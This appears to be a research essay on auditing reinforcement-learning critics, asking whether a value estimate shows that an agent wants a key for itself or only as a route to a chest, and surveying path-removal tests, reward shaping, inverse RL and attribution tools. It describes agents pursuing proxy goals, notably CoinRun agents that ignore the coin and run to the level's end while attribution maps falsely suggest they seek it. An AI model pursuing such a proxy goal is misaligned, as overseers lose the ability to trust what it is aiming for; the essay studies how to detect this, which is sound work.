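The agent also has to keep encountering the key. If it stops picking up keys once their value has dropped to 5, the estimate may stay near 5 because the agent gets no new evidence. Brown and Young's agents similarly kept preferences that their later training never tested.

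### Three reasons for a high score

Relearning shows what training rewards, but it reveals little about how the critic originally arrived at its score. If keys earn nothing, the key's score will end up at 0 whether it originally depended on a chest being present or only on the key. A path-removal test can distinguish these two cases before any relearning. It visibly cuts the route from a thing to reward and checks whether the agent still values the thing. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so any change in the score must come from the network's input.

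A path-removal test suits maze agents better than devaluation does. A rat can learn away from the lever that a pellet is bad, but a frozen network cannot learn that a chest has lost its contents. The network can only respond to something in the image, such as a missing chest or a wall blocking the path to the chest.

Together, the two tests separate three reasons why a key might have a high score when it leads to nothing:

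- The estimate is not yet updated. Someone emptied the chest out of sight, and the critic has no evidence of it.
- The estimate ignores visible evidence. The image shows that there is no chest to open, but the critic scores the key as before.
- Training sustains the value. The agent receives reward for the key itself, whether the designers meant it to or not.

The table gives the scores one would expect from three idealized critics, each of which scored the key at 10 in training.

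| Critic | Chest secretly emptied | Chest visibly gone | After relearning without a chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the chest into account, key unpaid | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the chest, key unpaid | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Takes the chest into account, key pays 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The left-hand column doesn't show what the critic values, because all three critics are making the best forecast they can from their observations. In the middle column, a score above 0 can mean either that the critic ignores the chest or that the key itself gives reward. To tell which, the experimenter has to compare the score with the reward still available. A score of 4 is correct if the key gives a reward of 4, but a score of 10 is too high whether or not it does.

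The causal criterion and the path-removal test can now disagree without contradiction. Retraining from scratch in mazes without chests picks out only the keys that training itself rewards. The path-removal test also picks out the critic that ignores the chest, which is the most likely counterpart of an extensively trained rat. The key is intrinsically valuable to that critic only in the thin sense that the score the critic gives it does not depend on where the key leads. If every maze in training had a chest, the critic was never penalized for ignoring it, and the high score may reflect a gap in the critic's experience more than a settled preference for keys.

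### Can a critic have ends at all?

A skeptic could say that even this is too much, because a critic trained by TD learning has neither means nor ends and only makes predictions, some of which are wrong. Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a simple actor-critic system supports the skeptic. In their diagram, the critic's goal is to make its estimate match the reward, which they write as maximizing −(R − Y)², where R is the reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest estimate. Neither goal concerns keys or chests. Daw and colleagues' account of cached values also supports the skeptic, because a stored number that contains no information about the outcome behind it cannot mark the key as a means to anything.

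The skeptic is right about the critic on its own. But Kenton and colleagues also describe the same system more coarsely, as a single agent that acts on the world to get reward, and at that level it makes sense to ask what the agent is pursuing. A neural critic that checks for a chest is also more flexible than a single stored number, because it can detect a broken route without planning ahead.

The differences between the critics in the table matter to an overseer because they correspond to different behavior, at least if the actor has learned to follow the critic's scores. If training doesn't reward keys and the critic's scores depend on the chest, the agent leaves keys alone once it can see that there is nothing to open. If the scores don't depend on the chest, the agent goes for keys anyway, but it loses the habit if training continues in mazes where keys are useless. If training rewards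 keys, the agent keeps collecting them and gets better at it with further training.

The two cases also need different remedies. If the critic ignores the chest, developers can add mazes with useless keys, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. If the reward function itself rewards keys, more training of the same kind only strengthens the behavior, so developers have to correct the reward function.

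## Can the critic's output alone settle the question?

An auditor who tries to read an agent's values from a trained critic's estimates, without running experiments, faces two obstacles. First, critics can give the same estimates on every training level but different estimates for a key in a level with no chest. Second, designers can rewrite the reward function in ways that change the critic's score for the key but not the agent's best choices.

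### Three critics that agree in training

Let k be 1 if the agent holds a key and 0 if it doesn't, in levels with no other key to find. Let c be 1 if the agent can reach a chest and 0 if it can't. Three possible critics are:

- Critic 1: V = 10kc
- Critic 2: V = 6k + 4kc
- Critic 3: V = 10k

If every training level has a reachable chest, c is always 1, and all three critics give 10 with the key and 0 without it. More data of the same kind will never separate them. They differ only when the chest is gone:

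| Critic | Key and chest | Chest only | Key only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column isolates the part of the score that the key and the chest contribute only together. It equals the first reading minus the second and third, plus the fourth. A critic that scores the key purely as a means to the chest has a large interaction, and a critic that ignores the chest has none. Computing the interaction takes all four readings, and training supplies only the first two. In general, any estimate that depends only on k and c has the form

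V = a + bk + dc + ekc

where e is the interaction. When c is always 1, this reduces to (a + d) + (b + e)k. Training then fixes the two sums, at 0 and 10, but not how each sum divides.

The training mazes of Langosco and colleagues had this gap because chests outnumbered keys, so an agent holding a key always had a chest left to open. An agent can have a key and no chest left to open only in levels with more keys than chests, such as those Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed into training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on a non-distinguishing level never penalizes a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, just as training with a chest always present never penalizes critic 3.

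Real mazes give a critic slightly more information, because some chests are farther away than others. But at Langosco and colleagues' discount factor, a distance of 50 steps barely lowers a chest's value, so training would barely penalize critic 3 for ignoring the distance. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away would be worth only 0.05, and a critic could hardly do well without taking chests into account.

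### The reward that a critic implies

A more careful auditor might ask what reward would make the critic's estimates correct. An accurate estimate equals the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging this gives the implied reward:

implied reward = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where E denotes the average over the states that might come next. In the worked example, where V(A) is 9 and V(K) is 10, taking the key implies a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Opening the chest ends the episode, so it implies a reward of 10 − 0 = 10. Both figures are right, and the key now looks like a mere means.

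This is less of a discovery than it seems. The implied reward minus the reward the agent actually receives is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed, and TD learning drives that error toward an average of zero. Where training has succeeded, the implied reward is therefore the reward the designers chose. It is also assigned to a step rather than an object, so the calculation gives the same 0 and 10 in the version of the worked example where the key itself gives the reward.

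The implied reward is more informative in situations that training left out. If the chest is gone and the agent stands still holding the key, the next state is the same as the current one, so the implied reward is V − 0.9V, or a tenth of the estimate. The three critics imply rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 per step. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10 at this discount factor, so critic 3's estimate would be accurate if the agent received that reward for holding the key.

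To get these numbers, the auditor has to know the agent's policy and the dynamics (which states follow from which actions). If the level ended after one more step, the same critics would imply rewards of 0, 6 and 10. A wrong assumption about the policy also leads to wrong rewards. With the chest in place, an auditor who knows that the agent opens it will compute a reward of 10, but one who assumes that the agent stands still will compute 1.

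Small errors matter too, because the calculation subtracts two numbers that are often nearly equal. At a discount factor of 0.999, critic 3 implies a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the useless key, and a 0.1% error in either value estimate would be just as large. If transitions are random, the auditor also has to average over many next states. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, a state worth 4.5 might lead with equal probability to states worth 10 and 0. Single observed steps would then imply rewards of −4.5 and 4.5, although the true figure is 0.

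The same subtraction is a standard step in some methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) fit a Q-function, which is like a value function but estimates the return after a particular action, to demonstrations. They then recovered the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, and the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. They also proved that for a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function.

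That result guarantees an answer for any set of numbers. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this for value functions. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function fits both. Finding a reward that fits critic 3 is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues that reward.

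An implied reward from intact levels may also not apply to levels where the key no longer works. In training, walking into a chest while holding a key always opens it, so the estimates cannot show whether the reward is for the move or for the opening. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the state that an action leads to, even a perfect Q-function for one environment does not constrain the action's expected reward in another environment where its results differ.

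### Moving the key's value into the reward

So far the reward function has been fixed. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Done carelessly, it changes what the agent should do, as with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, with terminal states at 0, and adds to the reward for each step

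F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, these extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all the later ones. The return from a state therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agent does next, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also show that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can change which policy is best.

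Now give holding the key a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the key | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for opening the chest | 10 | 0 |
| V(A), in the corridor | 9 | 9 |
| V(K), holding the key | 10 | 0 |
| Gain from opening the chest now rather than one step later | 1 | 1 |

The critic's value for holding the key has dropped to 0, but the optimal choices are unchanged. The shaped reward is 9 for the key and 0 for the chest. An agent still goes straight to the chest because it loses 1 for each step it delays after picking up the key.

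Designers have a good reason to do this. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that if the potential equals the best achievable value, the optimal value function is 0 everywhere, which would make it easy to learn. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal. The potential rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated journey. The flags had only instrumental value, and the more closely the potential matched their true value, the less of it was left for the critic to learn.

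An agent can want something for itself even when the critic scores it low. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent holds a key, forever, so that with a discount of 0.9, V(K) is 10. If we add a shaping potential of 10 for holding the key, the reward for each of those steps becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 and V(K) falls to 0, but the agent still fetches the key and keeps it.

The critic can also give a high score to something the agent has no use for. Suppose a worthless stone has a potential of −10. Picking it up now gives a reward of −9, and holding it gives a reward of 1 per step, so the value of holding it is 10. The return from picking it up is −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by doing so. The stone is also not a goal by the causal criterion, because the agent has no reason to follow it when someone moves it. Yet both the critic's estimate and the implied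 reward would suggest that the agent likes holding stones.

Agents can end up with such different estimates even without shaping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose Q-values start at the potential Φ. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable, even though their Q-values differ by Φ.

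Shaping leaves comparisons between actions in the same state unchanged, but these comparisons can't separate means from ends. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains, an expert's behavior shows which actions look better than others in a given state, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is what comes later. Recent methods have to deal with this gap explicitly. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first estimates Q-values from how an expert's actions compare with slightly different ones, then has to estimate a separate correction for each state before it can calculate the rewards.

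A critic whose training reward and dynamics are known is more informative than behavior in this respect. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Q-function determines the expected reward of every action in its environment, but that even complete knowledge of a policy that gives better actions higher probability does not determine the potential.

### What breaks the tie

Training on levels without chests would correct critic 3, and varied environments also help to recover an unknown reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that if two agents have the same reward function but dynamics or discount factors that differ in a suitable way, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor, for example, can distinguish two reasons for valuing a key. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding the key has a value of 10 whether the agent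 is about to open a chest for a reward of 10 or the key itself gives a reward of 1 per step forever. At 0.5, the first value is still 10 but the second is 2. To make this comparison, an auditor would have to train a second agent and critic.

Economists, who also infer preferences from choices, often treat the reward for one action in each state as known. In a classic study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, that action is replacing the engine. In the maze, an auditor who assumed that standing still always gives a reward of 0 would be wrong about an agent that likes holding keys, because that agent would be rewarded even while standing still. The assumption would turn a reward of 1 per step for holding a key into a reward of 9 for picking one up, which would obscure what the auditor wanted to know.

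If retraining is impractical, the auditor can run a path-removal test by deleting the chest from the image. This lowers critic 1's estimate by 10 and critic 2's by 4, and leaves critic 3's unchanged. The shaping described above preserves these differences if it shifts each critic's estimates by exactly the potential. After such shaping, all three estimates are 0 with the chest and −10, −4 and 0 without it.

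They do not survive if the potential depends on the chest. Suppose holding the key has a potential of 10 only while the agent can reach a chest. Critic 1 then gives 0 with or without the chest and so appears insensitive to it, while critic 3 rises from 0 to 10 when the chest disappears. The auditor can avoid this error by comparing each critic's estimate with the return the agent can actually get under the same shaped reward. Shaping shifts both by the same amount, so with the chest gone, the three critics' estimates exceed that return by 0, 6 and 10 under either potential.

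Designers can also build a critic that estimates a separate value for each type of reward, as Juozapaitis and colleagues do. Such a critic would attribute all 10 points to chests in the world with the chest, and to keys in the world where the key itself gives the reward. Separating the estimates could also clarify what is wrong with critic 3. If its estimate for chest rewards stayed at 10 after the chest disappeared, it would be making a false forecast about chests rather than expecting a reward for the key itself.

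Designers need to decide before training whether the critic's output will be enough. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an ordinary value function does not contain enough information to recover what an agent expected to happen. In their example, a starting state has two branches that each lead to a final reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent intends to take, so we cannot infer the intended branch from that value.

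As a remedy, Yau and colleagues train a second estimator alongside the first. This belief map estimates how often the agent will take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. In the corridor, the map would contain 1 for taking the key and 0.9 for opening the chest. Multiplying these by their rewards, 0 and 10, and adding the results gives the original value of 9 and shows that it comes from the chest. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values always agree in this way if both are tables that start at zero. They have no such proof for neural networks, which start from random weights, though the method worked in their experiments. In blackjack, it showed that a poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust.

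The impossibility argument is about what we can infer from value estimates. Yau and colleagues explicitly set aside the internal computations that produce those estimates, and critics 1 and 3 differ in these computations even on training levels.

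## What do attribution tools compute when applied to a critic?

If a critic scores a maze at 10, an attribution tool might assign 8 points to the key and 2 to the chest. These shares could distinguish the three critics from the previous section, which give the same estimates on every training level. With k = 1 if the agent holds a key and c = 1 if it can reach a chest, critic 1 computes 10kc, critic 2 computes 6k + 4kc and critic 3 computes 10k. Whether a tool can distinguish them depends on how it defines a share, especially on what it compares the maze with.

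### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency, the simplest tool, measures how quickly the estimate changes when one input changes slightly. For an image, this gives a number for every pixel, which researchers usually display as a heat map. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives that input's share of the estimate. When k and c are both 1, critic 1 has a gradient of 10 for both the key and the chest, so each gets a share of 10. The shares add up to 20, twice the estimate, because removing either object would lower the estimate by all 10 points, and the method counts that drop once for each object.

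Gradients also fail where the estimate has leveled off. Suppose a critic's estimate rises from 0 to 10 with the first key and stays at 10 with any more. For an agent with two keys, the gradient is 0, even though the estimate would fall to 0 without them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a similar example to argue for a different method, integrated gradients.

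Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the user wants explained. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂V(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. If the baseline has no key and no chest, k and c both equal α along the path. Critic 1's gradient for the key is 10c, which is 10α on the path and averages 5. By symmetry, its gradient for the chest also averages 5. For critic 2, the key's gradient is 6 + 4α, which averages 8, and the chest's is 4α, which averages 2. Critic 3's gradient is 10 for the key and 0 for the chest throughout.

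Each pair adds up to 10. At any point on the path, V rises at a rate equal to the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by how fast its input is moving. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total rise, V(x) − V(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each input's share is its own term in that sum, added up over the path, so the shares together equal the total rise.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 percent of the integral, and they advise checking that the shares add up to the right total. For critic 1, taking the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps gives each object 5(1 + 1/m), which is 5.25 with 20 steps instead of the exact 5.

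They also recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. But a black image removes the walls and the agent along with the key and the chest, so the shares would cover the effect of the whole scene, not just the objects the auditor is interested in. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing the baseline to fit the purpose. For instance, to explain a rejected loan application, one can keep the applicant's age in the baseline so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. An auditor could likewise keep the maze and remove only the objects of interest.

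### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. With n players, and v(S) for the payoff that a group S achieves on its own, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together can pass a bill, so whichever party joins second supplies the majority. Each party joins second in a third of the orders, and all three get a Shapley value of 1/3.

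For a critic, the players are parts of the input. A key and a chest can be added in two orders. Under critic 1, the key adds nothing if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, averaging 5. Under critic 2, it adds 6 or 10, averaging 8. The table gives the shares as (key, chest), along with the drop in the estimate when only the chest disappears.

| Critic | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Drop without the chest |
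|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 10 |
| 2 | (10, 4) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that they coincide for any function in which no term contains the same variable twice, which includes every critic of the form a + bk + dc + ekc. Both methods give the key b + e/2 and the chest d + e/2, splitting the interaction e equally.

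The chest can therefore get a share even if the critic has no interaction between key and chest. A fourth critic, −5 + 10k + 5c, is an example. When there is a chest, it also gives 10 with a key and 0 without one. Its shares are 10 for the key and 5 for the chest. The chest's share is the same as under critic 1, but here a key adds 10 points whether or not there is a chest. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs. To find them, an auditor still needs the critic's estimates for all four combinations of key and chest.

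The two methods can also disagree, and in Keys and Chests they probably would. Ignoring discounting, a critic that values keys only as a means should output about 10 × min(keys, chests), since each key opens one chest. A typical training maze might have one key and three chests. On the straight path from a baseline with none of either, keys are always scarcer than chests, so integrated gradients assigns all 10 points to the key and none to the chests. This makes a sensible critic look exactly like critic 3. Shapley values give 5 points to the key and 5 to the chests, because each is worthless without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective, but the Shapley answer is clearly more useful for this audit.

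Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The number of groups doubles with every added input, and a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, as near the limit of exact calculation. In a follow-up, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the critic's estimate when some inputs are hidden and another to output the Shapley values directly. If the auditor can remove whole objects from the maze, calculating exact Shapley values for two objects takes only four estimates.

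### Explaining estimates, actions and results

Beechey and colleagues point out that earlier work often confused three things one might want to explain about an agent:

- Behavior: how much each input contributes to the probability of an action.
- Outcomes: how much it contributes to the return the agent really gets, by informing what the agent does in that state.
- Predictions: how much it contributes to an estimate of the return.

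The share of the outcome and the share of the prediction can have opposite signs. In one example, an agent must guess a two-letter code made of A's and B's. It tries AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue has a positive share of the outcome because the agent uses it to choose a better second guess. The clue has a negative share of the prediction because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero correct letters would have left only one.

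A critic estimates the return, so auditing it requires explaining its predictions. An auditor who wants to know whether the actor cares about the same things also needs to explain the actor's behavior, because the finished agent acts without using its critic. Attributing outcomes mostly shows which information the agent needs to do well, not what it values.

However, Beechey and colleagues' definition of a prediction suits the audit poorly in another way. To work out what a critic would estimate without knowing some input, they average its estimates over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the remaining inputs. Suppose every training level has a chest and the agent holds a key half the time. With no inputs known, the average estimate is 5. Learning that there is a chest leaves it at 5, and learning that the agent holds a key raises it to 10. The key's share is therefore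 5 and the chest's is 0 for all three critics. The critics differ only in their estimates for levels without a chest, and this method can't distinguish them because it never uses those estimates.

Averaging these shares over many training states does not help either. In a state without a key, the key's share is −5, which cancels the 5 from a state with one. Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's share of the prediction averages to zero over the states the agent visits.

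### Comparing with mazes outside training

Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish the critics if its baseline resembles the training levels. With a baseline that has a chest but no key, only k changes along the path, so the attributions are (10, 0) for all three critics. The earlier results of (5, 5), (8, 2) and (10, 0) differ only because they used a baseline with neither object, which takes the critics outside the situations they were trained on.

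Researchers usually regard leaving the training distribution as a defect. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that common implementations splice together parts of different inputs, such as pieces of several handwritten digits, and run the model on the unrealistic result. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that such explanations depend on how a model behaves outside its data, which may be irrelevant in practice. They also find that methods that stay within the data depend too heavily on the data's distribution. For instance, if keys and chests always appeared together, averaging over visited states would give the chest half of critic 3's credit, even though critic 3's output doesn't depend on chests.

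The auditor wants to know how the critic behaves outside its training data, but some departures from training are more useful than others. The agent could encounter a maze with no chests, but not the half-faded chests that integrated gradients produces between the baseline and the real image, or a patch of black pixels where a chest was. A critic might respond oddly to these artificial images for reasons unrelated to keys, so the safest comparison is with a complete, playable level that differs only in the chest.

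### Removing a feature inside the network

Ablation and patching change activity inside the network and can leave the input image as it is. In an ablation, the experimenter finds a feature inside the network, such as a group of units that respond to chests, sets it to zero or to its average, and records how the critic's estimate changes. In patching, the experimenter replaces the feature's activity with its activity on another input. For example, one could run the critic on a maze without chests, save the activity of the chest detector, and insert it while the critic processes the original maze. If the detector carries all the information about chests that the critic uses, the estimate should fall by as much as it does when the chest is removed from the image. Patching has the advantage of inserting values that the network really produces.

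Unlike Shapley values, these drops don't add up to the estimate. Under critic 1, they total 20. This doesn't matter for testing whether the key's score depends on the chest, because the drop without the chest measures that dependence directly. Finding the right feature is the hard part, and a network may detect the same object in more than one way.

### An early application to CoinRun

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI combined several of these tools to study an agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. A single network produced both the agent's policy and its value estimate from a 64 × 64 image. The coin at the end of the level was the only source of reward, so the estimate amounted to the discounted probability of finishing the level.

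The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer, the third of five that scan the image for patterns. The critic's value for image x is V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the layer's activity and F is the rest of the calculation. The path ran from zero activity to A(x), so the attribution shares added up to V(x) − F(0). The layer had 32 channels at every position on a grid, too many to inspect one by one, so the researchers grouped them using non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns with no negative weights. It can't handle negative numbers, so they first separated the positive shares from the negative ones.

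They then labeled each pattern by looking at the parts of images that activated it most. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and others to moving enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The method also explained some of the critic's mistakes. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

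To check the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw pattern. Over 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the image, the unedited agent lost 32.20 percent of levels to them, so the network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws. The edit is good evidence that the pattern helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but the researchers tested its effect on the agent's actions, not on the critic's estimates. The edit could affect both because the agent's actions and the critic's estimates came from mostly the same network.

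Some shares had an unexpected sign, with buzzsaws appearing to raise the estimate in places. The team's best guess was that correlated features caused this. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, so training cannot distinguish them, just as it cannot distinguish critic 1 from critic 3. The attribution may describe the network's arithmetic correctly in both cases, but a share of 3 for the coin doesn't mean that the network predicts a greater benefit from coins than a network with a share of 1.

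The researchers also found that they needed many varied training levels to get any interpretable features. They therefore proposed a diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. To test it, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how many features in each agent responded consistently to recognizable objects. Averaged over both judges and two training runs, about 84 percent of features were interpretable with 100,000 levels, but only 14 percent with 1,000. Agents trained on few levels seemed to memorize them, using irrelevant background objects to track their progress. These results support the hypothesis, but the researchers still called it highly unproven. The ratings were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess the number of levels.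 If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for audits, because a critic that was never trained on useless keys is the most likely to overvalue keys and is also the least likely to have developed a clear feature for whether a key is still useful.

### Attribution to future rewards

All of these tools divide the critic's estimate among features of the present situation. But an auditor needs to know whether the critic scores the key highly because it predicts a future reward from a chest. An ordinary critic outputs only the total estimate, so some researchers build critics that output its parts separately.

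*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic's single estimate with a list. The list contains the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps and a final entry for everything later. The entries add up to the usual value. In the paper's example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure, which look similar. The lists are [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], which show that the coin route gives reward a little at a time and the treasure route gives it all at once at the end.

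Training such a critic is a variation on TD learning. The first entry is trained to predict the immediate reward. Each later entry is trained to match the previous entry's prediction for the next state, because a reward two steps away will be one step away after the agent moves.

In the worked example with the key, the corridor's value of 9 would become [0, 9], with nothing for taking the key and 9 for opening the chest a step later. Under the shaped reward from the previous section, which pays 9 for the key and nothing for the chest, the total is still 9 but the list is [9, 0]. Timing doesn't always distinguish reward for the key from reward for the chest, though. If the agent received 10 points for holding the key one step after picking it up, the list would again be [0, 9].

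Towers and colleagues also attributed the expected reward at different future steps to parts of the input. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the expected reward for the next step depended mainly on the ball. The expected reward 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. A similar analysis in a maze could test whether the reward predicted for opening a chest depends on a chest being visible.

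An auditor can't recover the list from an ordinary critic's total, so they have to retrain the agent. Towers and colleagues did this for three Atari games, starting from trained agents, and the new agents scored about as well as the old ones. But a retrained critic can match the original on familiar levels and still differ from it on others. An auditor who retrains critic 3 might therefore study a critic closer to critic 1.

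*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trains additional value functions without retraining the agent. These functions predict what will happen at each future step if the agent follows its existing policy. They can predict rewards or the probability of an event, such as opening a chest. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits values by time and by type of reward. It splits them by type by using a language model to rewrite the reward function's code as separate components, which can separate rewards that arrive at the same step.

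Ruggeri and colleagues' method treats the agent as a black box, so it forecasts the return the agent will get rather than the original critic's estimate. This makes it useful for checking the critic. If the forecast for a maze without chests is a return of 0 and the critic's estimate is 10, the critic has an excess value of 10, provided the forecasting network has been trained on such mazes.

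## What did attribution reveal about the CoinRun agent?

In CoinRun, attribution showed that the coin raised the critic's estimate, but the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, rather than to pursue the coin. Researchers discovered this by moving the coin, then tried several ways to find out what the critic had learned. This is the most fully documented case of how an attribution map compared with what the agent later did.

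### The coin on ordinary levels

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study described above, found that coins usually raised the critic's estimate. The researchers called positive attribution "good news", meaning a sign that the agent would collect the coin. An auditor who saw the attribution maps might reasonably have concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal.

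However, every level ended with both the coin and a long wall, and as Hilton and colleagues had warned, the network could divide the credit between them in many ways. To find out which of them mattered, someone had to separate the coin from the wall.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained their own agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random but reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin. Sometimes they ran into it by accident, and otherwise they went past it to the end of the level.

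jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post about the same experiments, then examined a critic. (The username jbkjr belongs to Koch.) They wanted to know whether only the actor ignored the coin or the critic did too. They ran OpenAI's published agent on the altered levels, and it behaved just like their own. The agent whose attribution maps had highlighted the coin was therefore not going after the coin. On these levels, the same attribution method generally gave the coin no positive share.

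jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the search for features on the altered levels. One feature had clearly detected coins on ordinary levels, but now several features responded to coins, and some of those features also responded to buzzsaws or colored ground. The network was still sensitive to the coin, but they could not tell how, and they called these results somewhat inconclusive.

A simpler method, plotting the critic's estimate over one complete run on an altered level, gave a clearer answer. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end.

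The original maps were right about ordinary levels, where the coin feature did add to the estimate. But they gave false reassurance about the agent's goal, because how much the coin contributes when it is by the wall doesn't show what it would contribute anywhere else. Attribution was supposed to improve on watching the agent play ordinary levels, which gives the same false reassurance.

### Why the coin's share might have disappeared

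Hilton agreed in the comments on the post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several weaknesses in the analysis of the critic.

The altered levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. OpenAI's agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a slightly different later version that lacks the gray squares in the top left corner. Those squares encode the agent's speed, and the network had learned to use them, so their absence could have affected the critic's estimates. Running the agent on the later version with the coin in its usual place would be a useful control. If the coin's share of the attribution disappeared there too, moving the coin would not be the explanation.

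jbkjr and Langosco also weakened their analysis by selecting the features on the altered levels. The method selects the patterns with the most attribution, so if the coin's share had only shrunk, the coin pattern might have dropped out of the selection while still contributing to the estimate. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their shares on the altered ones. The labels could also mislead, because coins can appear in most of the images that strongly activate a feature even if the feature gives coins little weight.

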